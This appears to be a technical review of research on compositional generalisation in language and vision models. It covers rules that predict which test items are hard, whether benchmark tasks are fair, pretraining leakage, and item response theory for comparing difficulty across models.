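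The chance rates use each model's average over all splits of a dataset, so some of the agreement may come from differences between splits. If every model scored 100% on one split and 0% on another of the same size, all four would agree on every item, compared with a chance rate of 12.5%, even though the items within each split were equally hard. The table shows that the models tend to fail on the same items, but it doesn't show how much difficulty varies within a split.

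### The least familiar structure

To explain these failures, Bogin and colleagues turn each target program into a graph that links each symbol to the ones directly below it and to neighbours that share its parent. In count(filter(black, find(dog))), "count" is above "filter", "filter" is above both "black" and "find", and "find" is above "dog". A local structure is a connected group of two to four symbols, such as count–filter or black–find. "Count" and "dog" don't form a pair, because no link joins them directly.

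The hypothesis is that an item is hard if its program contains a local structure that is missing from the training programs, unless they contain a similar one. Two identical structures have a similarity of 1. If two structures have the same shape and differ in exactly one symbol, their similarity is the similarity between those two symbols. Otherwise it is 0.

Two symbols are similar if they occur in similar contexts in the training programs. For each kind of context (the symbols above, below, to the left and to the right), their Jaccard similarity is the number of symbols that occur with both divided by the number that occur with either. Their overall similarity is the average of these values over the kinds of context that at least one of them has.

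The easiness of a program p is then

easiness(p) = min over s in p of [ max over t in training of sim(s, t) ],

where s and t are local structures. Each structure in the test program gets the score of its closest match in training, and the lowest of these scores becomes the score of the whole item.

Suppose the training programs are first(reverse(list)), last(reverse(list)), last(sort(list)) and length(sort(list)), and the test program is first(sort(list)). Only the pair first–sort is new. Three training pairs differ from it in one symbol. Every program also has a start marker above its top symbol, so "first", "last" and "length" all have the same parent.

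| Pair in training | Symbols compared | Parents in common | Children in common | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last–sort | first, last | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0.75 |
| first–reverse | sort, reverse | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.67 |
| length–sort | first, length | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0.50 |

The closest match scores 0.75. The other pairs in the test program occurred in training and score 1, so the program's easiness is 0.75. It would fall to 0.5 without the two training programs that begin with "last".

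### How well the rule predicts failures

Bogin and colleagues call an item easy if most of the four models got it right and hard if most got it wrong, and leave out items on which the models split evenly. They evaluate the rule with the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen easy item has a higher easiness score than a randomly chosen hard one, with equal scores counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of about 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

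| | COVR | Overnight, generated | Overnight, paraphrased | Schema2QA | ATIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structures of 2 symbols | 93.3 | 84.6 | 67.9 | 78.9 | 75.8 |
| Up to 3 symbols | 93.1 | 91.0 | 74.8 | 81.6 | 78.7 |
| Up to 4 symbols | 92.1 | 88.0 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| 2 symbols, no links between neighbours | 91.9 | 78.0 | 65.8 | 75.9 | 67.7 |
| 2 symbols, no links between parent and child | 77.2 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 61.0 | 64.1 |
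| 2 symbols, exact matches only | 85.1 | 82.3 | 67.2 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
| Adjacent symbols in the written program | 88.5 | 58.2 | 52.4 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| Program length | 49.7 | 45.9 | 55.3 | 43.4 | 47.4 |

With the best structure size for each dataset, the AUC is between 78.4 and 93.3. Parent-child links matter most. Giving credit for similar structures barely helps on Schema2QA but does help on COVR, where a split often divides a group of similar symbols between training and test. Scores are lowest on the human paraphrases, probably because some errors there come from ambiguous or unfamiliar wording, which the rule can't detect because it uses only the program.

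Program length predicts which test items are hard no better than a random number does. But these splits don't put short programs in training and long ones in the test set, so length may still matter when the two sets differ in length.

The position of the errors also supports the rule. In one COVR item, the program had to place "exists" directly under "or", a pair that was missing from training. All four models wrote the program correctly up to that point, and then each wrote a different wrong symbol. Among wrong answers to COVR items with a missing pair, 76.5% first went wrong at the second symbol of such a pair. The share was 28% to 45% on the other datasets, so many errors there probably have other causes.

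Bogin and colleagues also created splits that the rule predicts to be hard, by holding out a structure together with all similar ones. Average accuracy on COVR was 19.7% on these splits, 92.6% when they held out only half of the similar structures, and 94.6% when they held out programs at random. This experiment is stronger evidence for the rule than a correlation, although the 19.7% comes from only four splits with widely varying results.

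The rule can also score a whole split by averaging the easiness of its items. Across 124 splits of COVR, this average correlated with accuracy at 0.62 to 0.79, depending on the structure size, while compound divergence (with its sign reversed) correlated at 0.36. Across 50 splits of Overnight, the correlations were 0.83 to 0.91 for average easiness and 0.60 for compound divergence. Compound divergence predicted accuracy much less well on these datasets than on CFQ, where Keysers and colleagues had built the splits to cover a wide range of divergences.

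Like the agreement rates, the AUC pools items from all splits of a dataset, so a rule that only separated hard splits from easy ones could score well. The high correlations across splits suggest that this explains at least part of the result.

### Is the difficulty in the item?

Bogin and colleagues infer from the agreement between the four models that difficulty depends mostly on the item and the training set, not on the model. The inference is weak because the models have a lot in common. If four copies of one network, trained with different random seeds, all failed on the same items, a different kind of network might still succeed on them. T5 and BART are less alike than four such copies, but both are Transformers pretrained on large amounts of text, and their accuracy was similar.

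The paper includes one test on a different design, which combines an LSTM decoder with BERT, a pretrained Transformer that reads the sentence. The rule still works for this design on most of the datasets. With structures of up to four symbols, its AUC was 82.6 on COVR, 85.8 and 72.8 on the two versions of Overnight, and 79.6 on ATIS, but only 60.9 on Schema2QA.

But the set of hard items changed. The LSTM design scored 70.0% on COVR, while the weakest of the four Transformers scored 85.4%, so that Transformer was right and the LSTM design wrong on at least 15% of the items. On Schema2QA, the same comparison gives a minimum of about 24%. The two designs may order items by difficulty similarly, but whether a given item is hard depends on which design a researcher uses. The LSTM design also includes BERT, itself a Transformer, which limits how much it differs from the other four. Bogin and colleagues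 tried replacing BERT with an LSTM, but accuracy was too low even on a random split.

Studies of other tasks have found that models share errors partly because the models themselves are alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard (13% by chance) and 60% on the other (33% by chance). On the first leaderboard, which lists 349 models, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. This may be because some questions have a plausible wrong answer that misleads almost any model, but models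 from different companies also learn from much of the same text.

High overall agreement between models can also hide disagreement. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) reports that every model tested was right on 46.0% of ImageNet validation images and every model was wrong on 11.5%. Clear differences between models appeared only after these two groups were removed. On the COVR splits, the corresponding remainder is the 17.5% of items on which the four models disagreed. The difficulty rankings for the four models could be nearly the same for the easiest and hardest items but differ a lot for those in between.

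### Later tests on larger models

In *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022) checked the idea on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Instead of fine-tuning it, they put 24 training examples in each prompt, chosen either by similarity to the test question or by how many of the program's likely structures they covered. The items that Codex failed with both methods were the most likely to contain a local structure missing from the training set, and T5 also did worst on them. Levy and colleagues conclude that the same items are difficult for T5 and Codex, despite the models' different training.

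Their accuracy figures are less favourable to this conclusion. GeoQuery is a set of questions about US geography, and the test programs here follow patterns absent from training. COVR-10 consists of ten COVR splits, each testing local structures missing from its training set.

| | GeoQuery | COVR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 85.9% | 21.5% |
| Codex, random examples in the prompt | 49.7% | 69.4% |
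| Codex, examples that cover the words of the question | 82.1% | 78.1% |

COVR-10 was much harder than GeoQuery for T5, but easier for Codex with random examples in the prompt. When the examples covered the words of the question, the two datasets were about equally hard for Codex. Levy and colleagues suggest that random examples worked well on COVR-10 because its vocabulary is small. Codex could therefore often write structures that weren't in the training set, and which dataset was harder depended on both the model and the prompt.

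In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea on GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all now old models. They drew the steps of problems such as long multiplication as a graph, and found that the partial computations needed for a problem tended to be more common in the training data when the model solved it than when it failed. Their measure counts how often a piece occurs, while the rule of Bogin and colleagues depends only on whether it occurs at all.

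Pretraining causes the same problem for this rule as for compound divergence. A structure missing from the fine-tuning data or the prompt may still be familiar to the model, a problem that *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) calls combination leakage. The rule will then rate items as harder than they are. This may have happened with Codex, since "or" followed by a test of existence is common in ordinary code.

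The rule also assumes that the model must write out the program. If the model must give the program's result instead, the rule can miss what Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalence. With the four training programs in the example above, length(reverse(list)) has an easiness of 0.75, the same as first(sort(list)). But length(reverse(list)) always gives the same result as length(sort(list)), which is in the training set.

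Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define a measure for single items that needs only the data and uses answers instead of programs. Suppose inputs have three symbols and training includes ABX, CDX and ABY. If ABX and CDX have the same answer, that is some evidence that AB and CD are interchangeable, in which case CDY should have the same answer as ABY. The measure, k, is the number of shared contexts that support such a substitution, provided none contradicts it. In this example, k is 1. If no chain of substitutions connects an item to a training example, its k is 0.

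Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on 10,000 examples of randomly generated functions with 50 symbols. Accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%, on items with a k of 0. On the other items, accuracy rose earlier in training the higher their k. Calculating k requires no model, but how much evidence is enough depends on the learner and on how long it trains. One shared context is enough in principle, and half as many examples would have provided that for every test item made of familiar parts, but the network needed more in practice.

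### Predicting errors from inside a model

Other researchers give up model-independence and predict the errors of one particular model. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this from the model's internal activations in *Adversarial Concept Search*. Their aim is to find situations in which a model is likely to fail, without running it on examples of those situations, according to a November 2026 post of the same title from the Kempner Institute, an AI institute at Harvard.

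The method treats each concept as a direction in the space of a model's activations. A model has to represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, so some directions must lie close together. Lu and colleagues expect errors when a task needs several concepts at once and their directions are close. If aᵢ is the direction of concept i and S the set of concepts that the task needs, their interference score is

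CI = max over i in S of [ (1/|S|) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)| ],

where the sum runs over the other concepts j in S. The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Suppose a command needs "jump", "left" and "twice", with cosines of 0.1 between "jump" and "left", 0.2 between "jump" and "twice", and 0.6 between "left" and "twice". The sums are 0.3 for "jump", 0.7 for "left" and 0.8 for "twice", so the score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

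They tested the score on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, using two-hop tasks mostly from Khandelwal and Pavlick. They kept only questions whose two hops the model had answered correctly. It still failed on 78.4% of these, which is its conditional compositionality gap. They then ranked the questions from highest interference score to lowest and calculated, at each point in the list, the share of questions so far that the model had failed. This share averaged 0.873 over the list, compared with 0.784 for a random order, so the score identifies likely failures better than chance. However, its correlation with correct answers was only −0.21, so it predicts the result on any single question poorly.

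The result also depends on how one processes the activations. Lu and colleagues identified types of prompt by inspecting plots, then subtracted the average activation for each type. Without the subtraction, the ranking was slightly worse than random. They also used a tenth of the data to choose a layer of the network, so the method needs some composed questions with known results.

The rule of Bogin and colleagues needs the whole training set and the correct program, but no model. Researchers can compute the interference score without the training data if they have access to a model's activations, so they can use it on open models whose training data are secret. It can also rank whole tasks for one model, since tasks with more interference had lower accuracy. But Lu and colleagues don't compare raw scores between models, because a model's size and training change the scale of its scores.

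Their experiments on SCAN, with small Transformers trained from scratch, suggest how much of this difficulty comes from the data. They trained many copies of one network on the same examples with different random seeds, and kept the 75 that made enough errors to study. If the data alone determined which items were hard, one copy's difficulty ranking should predict a second copy's errors as well as the second copy's own ranking does. On average, a copy's own ranking predicted its errors better than about 55% of the rankings from other copies did, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The difference is small but unlikely to be an accident (p = 0.008), and no measure based only on the data could predict it.

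## When the training data do not settle the right answer

Two copies of a network can learn different rules from the same examples if both rules fit those examples. A test that accepts only one rule then penalises the other copy, even though the training data did not settle which rule was right. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) illustrates the problem with English adjectives. Most adjectives that can follow a verb can also come before a noun, as in "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat". But "asleep" works only after the verb, so "the asleep cat" is wrong.

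Suppose a learner has seen "sleepy" and "asleep" only after a verb and must now judge whether "the sleepy cat" and "the asleep cat" are grammatical. If it treats the words alike, it gets exactly one right, and if it treats them differently, it has to guess which one is the exception. Its expected score is 50% either way, and a better architecture wouldn't help. English speakers get both right because they have met the words in many other sentences.

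### What counts as a fair task

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) calls a training set fair if it determines the intended generalisation. By the no-free-lunch argument, no training set does this for every possible learner, so the paper's definition relies on one baseline learner. This learner receives a tree that shows how each example breaks down into steps, and the correct result of every step. It memorises the results in a separate table for each operation. The training set is fair if the finished tables give the right answer for every possible example, which happens when each operation has occurred with each of its possible inputs.

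Their small example uses statements of the form "if p, then q" and "if p, then not q", where p and q are each true or false. In logic, such a statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. There are eight statements, and four are enough for training:

| Training statement | Second part | Whole statement |
|---|---|---|
| If true, then false | false | false |
| If true, then not false | true | true |
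| If false, then not true | false | true |
| If false, then true | true | true |

"If true, then not true" isn't one of the rows. But the third row shows that "not true" is false, and the first row shows that an if-then statement is false when its first part is true and its second part is false.

Whether a test is fair depends on the tree used to describe the task. On the grid of colours and shapes, if the tree treats joining a colour to a shape as an operation, the diagonal test is unfair, because that operation never receives "red" and "square" together in training. If the tree treats the colour name and the shape name as two separate outputs, the same test is fair, because each operation has received all its possible inputs in training.

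A task can be hard even when it is fair, meaning that the training data settle every answer. Geiger and colleagues built such a task, in which a network must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not", and the 500,000 training examples include the correct result of each step in working out the answer. Four standard networks trained from scratch scored between 47% and 54%, while guessing would score 33%. Two networks that processed both sentences together, following the tree of these steps, scored 80% and 90%. Because the task was fair, the low scores are evidence about the networks and not just about the training data.

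### Names and phrases in COGS

Jabbar and colleagues applied the idea to two tasks from COGS, a test in which models translate English sentences into logical forms. The first task tests lexical generalisation, the use of a known word in a known structure. A name such as Paula appears in training only by itself, paired with its logical form, while other names appear as subjects and objects. The test then uses Paula as a subject or object. The second task tests structural generalisation. In training, prepositional phrases modify only objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), but in the test they modify subjects ("The cake on the plate burned").

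A small Transformer trained from scratch scored 0.98 on the names and 0.00 on the phrases. On ReCOGS, a revised version that removes some incidental difficulties in the logical forms, it scored 0.92 and 0.01. It had learned the basic task, since it scored 0.99 on ordinary test sentences in the original version and 0.95 in ReCOGS.

Jabbar and colleagues explain the success on names by two inferences. The logical form of Paula looks like those of other names, so the model can put it in the same category. The other names then show where a name can go. To test this, they changed the ReCOGS training data in three ways:

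| Training data | Accuracy, name as subject | Accuracy, name as object |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Paula's logical form looks like a verb's | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| No name ever appears as a subject | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| No name ever appears as an object | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The second row supports the first inference, since one misleading entry was enough to ruin performance. The third row supports the second inference, because the lexical task became nearly as hard as a structural one once no name appeared as a subject in training.

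The last row fits less well. The model got 62% of the objects right even though no name appeared as an object in training. Withholding subjects lowered accuracy on objects more than withholding objects did, and Jabbar and colleagues have no explanation for this. A missing position makes a task harder, but how much harder varies widely.

In the original training data, prepositional phrases never modify subjects. Jabbar and colleagues added examples that do, but only with "beside", leaving "in" and "on" restricted to objects. Accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.87. Even if a third of the test sentences used "beside" and the model got all of them right, it would have needed to get about 80% of the others right to reach 0.87. Jabbar and colleagues conclude that the original task is ill-posed, because its training data are as consistent with a ban on prepositional phrases in subjects as with the intended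 rule.

This conclusion goes somewhat too far. A ban on phrases modifying subjects would rule out sentences like "The cake on the plate burned", but it wouldn't change what they mean. Someone who hears "the asleep cat" may think it ungrammatical and still understand it. The training data leave open whether phrases can modify subjects, but they provide more evidence about what such a sentence would mean.

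### Whether people make the same leap

Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, accept that the training data fit several rules, and argue that such a test does this on purpose, so that the learner's answer shows which rule it prefers. In their view, evidence that people prefer the intended rule was missing.

In one experiment, 68 adults studied an invented language of eight words through short videos in which one shape hits another. The verb came first, and an adjective meaning "blue" followed its noun. In training, the adjective only described the shape that was hit. In the test, the shape doing the hitting was sometimes blue as well. Twenty-six participants learned the language well enough to describe five repeated scenes perfectly. They gave the intended answer, which attached the adjective to the subject, 88%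 of the time, and 22 of them did so consistently.

The participants might have been copying English, in which "the blue star" can be a subject, so in a second experiment the adjective meant that a shape cracked because it was hit. English can express such a result for an object, as in "the man wiped the table clean", but not for a subject. "The man wiped the table exhausted" can't mean that the wiping exhausted him. This time 55 of 112 participants learned the language, and they gave the intended answer 68% of the time.

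Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults bring to the experiment a lifetime of language and an ability to learn quickly from a few examples, and that a network trained from scratch has neither. They also doubt that the second experiment rules out the influence of English, because a participant may have meant "the broken circle hit the triangle", which is an ordinary English pattern.

The reply is convincing about the comparison with untrained networks, but it does not refute the main result, that people who had seen the adjective only on objects usually extended it to subjects. The videos may have encouraged them to do so, since the language had no other way to mention that the hitting shape was blue. The result may also not carry over to COGS, because Kim and Smolensky tested adjectives rather than prepositional phrases. If it does, a model's score on the moved phrases shows how closely its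 inductive bias matches that of people, which is worth knowing but is different from how difficult the task is.

### Evidence that falls short of settling the answer

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, object that Geiger and colleagues' definition of fairness is too strict. Geiger and colleagues present their condition as sufficient for a fair task but elsewhere call it a minimal requirement. If it were a requirement, no test of structural generalisation would be fair, even though people regularly understand sentences with structures they have never encountered.

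Their experiment shows that a model can learn the moved phrases without seeing one. They rebuilt COGS and added other kinds of noun phrase to the training sentences, but never a prepositional phrase in a subject. Each row below includes the additions above it, and the figures are averages over 12 small Transformers trained from scratch:

| Added to training | Accuracy on phrases in subjects |
|---|---|
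| Only more sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| Subjects like "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% |
| Objects of the same kind | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of phrase | 92.4% |

Moisio and colleagues attribute the rise to type diversity, the number of different ways to build a phrase of a given type. If many kinds of noun phrase occur as both subjects and objects, the training data provide more evidence that noun phrases form one category. The new tenses add no variety to noun phrases, and their small effect is well within the variation between runs.

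The last step is less impressive than it looks because the artificial phrases, such as "the dog a2 a deck", link two nouns with a single word, as a prepositional phrase does. A model may therefore have learned to treat the linking words as extra prepositions. Accuracy in the middle of the table also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 18 points, but the rise from 1.7% to about 70% is far too large to be due to chance.

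Strictly, none of these additions settles the answer, because a ban on prepositional phrases in subjects fits the largest training set as well as it fits the original one. But the additions make the ban an odd exception to a pattern that every other noun phrase follows. A learner can use this kind of graded evidence, which Geiger and colleagues' all-or-nothing definition of fairness does not capture.

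Compound divergence can rise when this evidence increases, even though the test becomes easier. In a second set of experiments, Moisio and colleagues kept the SCAN test set fixed and added nonsense words and sentence patterns to the training data. Accuracy rose from between 0% and 3% to between 60% and 90%, for both new words and new structures. Compound divergence also rose, because the additions made the training set less like the test set. Its correlation with accuracy was between 0.89 and 0.96.

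### What this does to a ranking

A model can score near zero on COGS for reasons that have little to do with composition. In the other two structural tasks, which test deeper nesting, the correct answers contain variable names that never occur in training. Moisio and colleagues leave these tasks out because a model of this kind has practically no chance of producing a symbol that was absent from its training outputs.

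The raw score is lower on the moved phrases (0%) than on the inference task of Geiger and colleagues (about 50% for standard networks). The score on the phrases mostly reflects missing evidence, since adding a few sentences with "beside" to the training data raised it to 87%. The inference task stayed unsolved even though its training data already contained everything the baseline learner needs, so that score reflects what the networks did with sufficient evidence. Putting both on one scale of difficulty is unfair to every model, because each loses marks on the phrases unless its inductive bias or earlier training happens to favour the rule the test designer had in mind.

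Jabbar and colleagues propose that designers describe in advance how a learner could get from the training data to the intended answers. If there is no such route, or different routes lead to different answers, the task is not well-posed. A designer could also repeat their experiment with "beside" on any new benchmark. If a little extra evidence removes most of the errors, the original score was a poor measure of how hard the rule is to learn.

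### What pretraining adds

Pretraining can supply the missing evidence. Jabbar and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base, a 2019 language model with 220 million parameters, on the unchanged ReCOGS training set. It scored 0.76 on the moved phrases, compared with about zero for the small Transformer. Subjects like "the cake on the plate" are common in ordinary English text, so T5's pretraining data already included such sentences. But T5 is also about 50 times larger than the small Transformer, and without a T5 trained from scratch for comparison, it isn't certain how much of the gain came from pretraining.

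Whether this help is legitimate depends on what the test is for. Jabbar and colleagues regard COGS as a test of translating sentences into logical forms. T5's training data predate COGS by a year, so they are unlikely to have included any of its logical forms, and the model still had to work out the translation. If the test is instead meant to show whether a model can handle a sentence structure it has never seen, the same pretraining exposes the model to the structures the split was meant to withhold, and T5's score is evidence of lexical generalisation at most.

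For later models, even the first defence is uncertain. COGS has been public since 2020, so a model trained on web data after that may have seen its logical forms and even its test answers. A high score could then mean that pretraining settled the target, that the combinations were familiar, or that the model had memorised the answers, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

*Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* avoids the problem by holding out no examples. In its task, a string of four letters determines a four-by-four grid of symbols. Each position in the string controls four cells of the grid and has two possible letters, so there are 16 possible strings. The model sees all 16 with their grids and must write a program that produces the grids.

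The score depends on how compactly the program describes the examples. A program that lists every case needs 16 lines with 4 letters and 16 cells each, or 320 entries. A program that uses the structure needs only 8 lines, one for each letter and its four cells, or 40 entries. Every wrong grid adds 20 entries to the total, L, and the score is

C = 100 × (320 − L) / 280,

with L kept between 40 and 320. A program with 40 entries and three wrong grids has an L of 100 and scores about 79.

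The paper tested models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 57.1 for square blocks, 27.3 for columns and 0.7 for randomly chosen cells. All four versions are equally compositional, and the examples fully settle the answer in each. A likely reason for the differences is that the model reads the grid as text, row by row, so the cells of a column are far apart. A lack of programming skill is an unlikely cause, because four models wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time when they received the rules for the random cells in plain English.

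This method removes the undetermined answers and the held-out combinations that could leak, but it doesn't measure the same thing as an ordinary test. The same four models also took an ordinary test, in which they saw 8 of the 16 examples and produced the remaining grids. Their accuracy had no significant correlation with their scores for writing rules. On the row version, Qwen-Max got every grid right but scored only 46.7 for its programs. On the column version, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning got 53% of the grids right and scored 0 for its programs, while QwQ-Plus got 10% right and scored 23.3. A model can evidently complete a pattern it can't describe. The scoring also relies on hand-made rules for converting each program into a table, which limits it to simple tasks for now.

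### Right answers without compositional features

Success on a well-designed split doesn't show how a model succeeded. In *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) trained small networks from scratch to take a picture of a single coloured object on a black background, follow an instruction, and draw the resulting picture. The instruction was to move the object six pixels left or up in one version of the task, and to rotate it by 90 or 180 degrees in the other. Training covered four of the eight combinations of shape, colour and instruction.

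On the combination furthest from training, a Transformer, two other standard networks and a network designed to recognise objects failed to draw a single picture correctly in either version of the task. A fifth network got 100% on the moving task. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis had built it to copy whole rows and columns of pixels from the old picture to the new one, which suits movement but not rotation. When trained on the rotation task, it failed on new combinations, as the others had.

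The model's last layer records where each pixel of the new picture came from, so they could check whether it had learned to pick out the object and move it. Instead, it shifted entire rows and columns, including the background. They conclude that accuracy on out-of-distribution data is not enough to show that a model has learned reusable parts, and that researchers should also test it on several tasks and examine its internal features.

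The failure on rotation supports this conclusion better than the moving background does. A background pixel is counted as misplaced if it comes from anywhere but its original position. But the background is plain black, so moving pixels around within it doesn't change the finished picture. The training data didn't settle whether the background should stay still, so the network's design determined whether it did.

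## Comparing tasks across models of different ability

Even when the training data determine every answer, how much accuracy a model loses under a distribution shift depends on how good it already was. The same increase in difficulty may lower a weak model's accuracy by 23 points and a strong model's by only 7, and on another task the strong model may lose more. The compositionality gap has this problem too, because excluding questions whose parts a model doesn't know fails to put models of different ability on one scale.

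People who design exams have long had to compare questions that different students answered. Their main tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question, or item, and the ability of each test-taker from the same table of right and wrong answers. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. For a test-taker of ability θ and an item of difficulty β, it gives

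P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is 1 higher, and 95% when it is 3 higher.

### Equal shifts with unequal gaps

Suppose a shift adds exactly 1 to the difficulty of every item. The items of task A start at difficulty 0 and those of task B at 3:

| | Model of ability 0 | Model of ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A, accuracy before and after | 50% → 27% | 95% → 88% |
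| Task A, gap | 23 points | 7 points |
| Task B, accuracy before and after | 5% → 2% | 50% → 27% |
| Task B, gap | 3 points | 23 points |

Ranking the shifts by the size of the gap makes task A's shift look much harder with the weak model and task B's look much harder with the strong model, even though the two shifts are equal. A model loses the most accuracy on the task where it started near 50%, because the accuracy curve is steepest there and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%.

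A common remedy is to divide the gap by the starting accuracy. The weak model then loses 46% of its accuracy on task A and 62% on task B, and the strong model loses 8% and 46%. Task B now ranks as the harder shift for both models, but this ranking is wrong.

In the Rasch model, the right scale is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals θ − β. It falls by 1 for both models on both tasks. The log-odds of a model's average accuracy on a test also fall by about 1, but only if the items are about equally difficult. If half of them have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3, a model of ability 0 goes from 50% to 45% when every item becomes harder by 1, and the log-odds of its average accuracy fall by only 0.2.

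The choice of scale matters for real tasks as well. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned over 31,000 image networks from nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. Two of their ten tasks, PACS and DomainNet, require a network to recognise objects in one style of picture, such as sketches, after fine-tuning on another, such as photographs. These are the average results for two of the architectures, with the last two rows calculated from the published averages:

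| | Deit, PACS | Deit, DomainNet | DenseNet, PACS | DenseNet, DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the familiar style | 97% | 68% | 94% | 61% |
| Accuracy on other styles | 67% | 30% | 48% | 21% |
| Gap in points | 30 | 39 | 46 | 40 |
| Share of accuracy lost | 31% | 57% | 49% | 65% |
| Fall in log-odds | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The three vision transformers, including Deit, lose more points of accuracy on DomainNet than on PACS, while the other six architectures, including DenseNet, lose more on PACS. DomainNet is harder for all nine when measured by the share of accuracy lost, but PACS is harder for all nine when measured by the fall in log-odds. Since these two scales give opposite rankings, agreement among models doesn't show that a scale is the right one.

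Log-odds do not always rank tasks the same way for every model either. In Terra Incognita, a network must recognise animals in photographs from a new camera location. All nine architectures lost more points there than on PACS, but in log-odds only three did, and the other six lost more on PACS. These are averages over several pairs of datasets, so small differences mean little, but some of the disagreement is too large to dismiss. The log-odds for Mixer fell by 2.2 on PACS and 2.6 on Terra Incognita, while those for ResNet-50 fell by 2.9 and 2.4.

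### When comparisons don't depend on who is tested

If the Rasch model holds, one can compare two items without knowing how able the test-takers were. Take items of difficulty 0 and 1, and consider only the models that get exactly one of them right. A model of ability 0 gets only the easier item right 37% of the time and only the harder one 13% of the time. For a model of ability 3, the figures are 11% and 4%. Before rounding, the ratio is 2.7 to 1 in both cases, because ability cancels out:

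P(only item 1 right) / P(only item 2 right) = e^(β₂ − β₁).

Rasch called this property specific objectivity. The comparison is objective because any group of test-takers yields the same result, apart from chance, and specific because this holds only for the kinds of test-takers and items that Rasch's model fits. One laboratory could test weak AI models and another strong ones, and both would estimate the same difference in difficulty between two tasks, apart from chance. No other measure in common use comes as close to comparing tasks independently of the AI models tested, but this one relies on strong assumptions.

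One assumption is that every item separates strong models from weak ones at the same rate. A more general version of the formula multiplies θ − β by the item's discrimination. Suppose two items both have difficulty 1, but their discriminations are 2 and 0.5. A model of ability 0 gets the first right 12% of the time and the second 38% of the time. A model of ability 2 gets them right 88% and 62% of the time, so the first item is harder for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one.

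The Rasch model also gives each test-taker a single ability. Zhou and colleagues found that a language model's scores on knowledge depended mostly on its size, while models that reason step by step did better on logic and quantities, even when they were small. A history question may therefore be harder than a logic puzzle for a small reasoning model but easier for a large ordinary one. In the same study, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters answered 70% of the questions correctly and an ordinary Llama model with 405 billion answered 68%, so a single ability score would treat them as nearly the same.

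Lastly, models of equal ability must have the same weaknesses. If one network fails on sketches and another on paintings, the difference in difficulty between sketches and paintings depends on the network.

### Averaging over many models

Wenzel and colleagues use a simple pooled measure. They define a task's difficulty as

(average familiar accuracy − average shifted accuracy) / average familiar accuracy,

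where the averages cover all the networks and all the datasets in the task. Dividing by familiar accuracy helps when a model could hardly do the task in the first place. Deit lost 1.4 points on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, and 1.4 points on RXRX1, a set of microscope images of cells. But it started at about 73% on iWildCam and under 8% on RXRX1, so it lost 2% of its accuracy on the first and 19% on the second.

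Like any pooled measure, the average gap depends on the mix of models. Across the nine architectures, it is slightly larger on PACS than on DomainNet (38 points against 37), but across the three transformers alone, it is larger on DomainNet (37 against 33). Adding a few more transformers would therefore reverse the order without any change to the tasks.

A pool can also consist of copies of one network. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained copies of ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each test image, they averaged the copies' predicted probabilities p for each class and calculated the entropy,

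s = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

They then averaged s over training and called the result the image's confusion score. If half the copies give a picture a 100% probability of being a cat and half give it a 100% probability of being a dog, s is 0.69. With ten classes, s can be at most 2.3.

The score doesn't use correct labels, so it can't reveal an error that all the copies share. If every copy confidently classifies a picture of a plane above the sea as a ship, the picture's score is close to 0. Şimşek and colleagues observed errors of this kind, although most of the drop in accuracy came from images with high scores.

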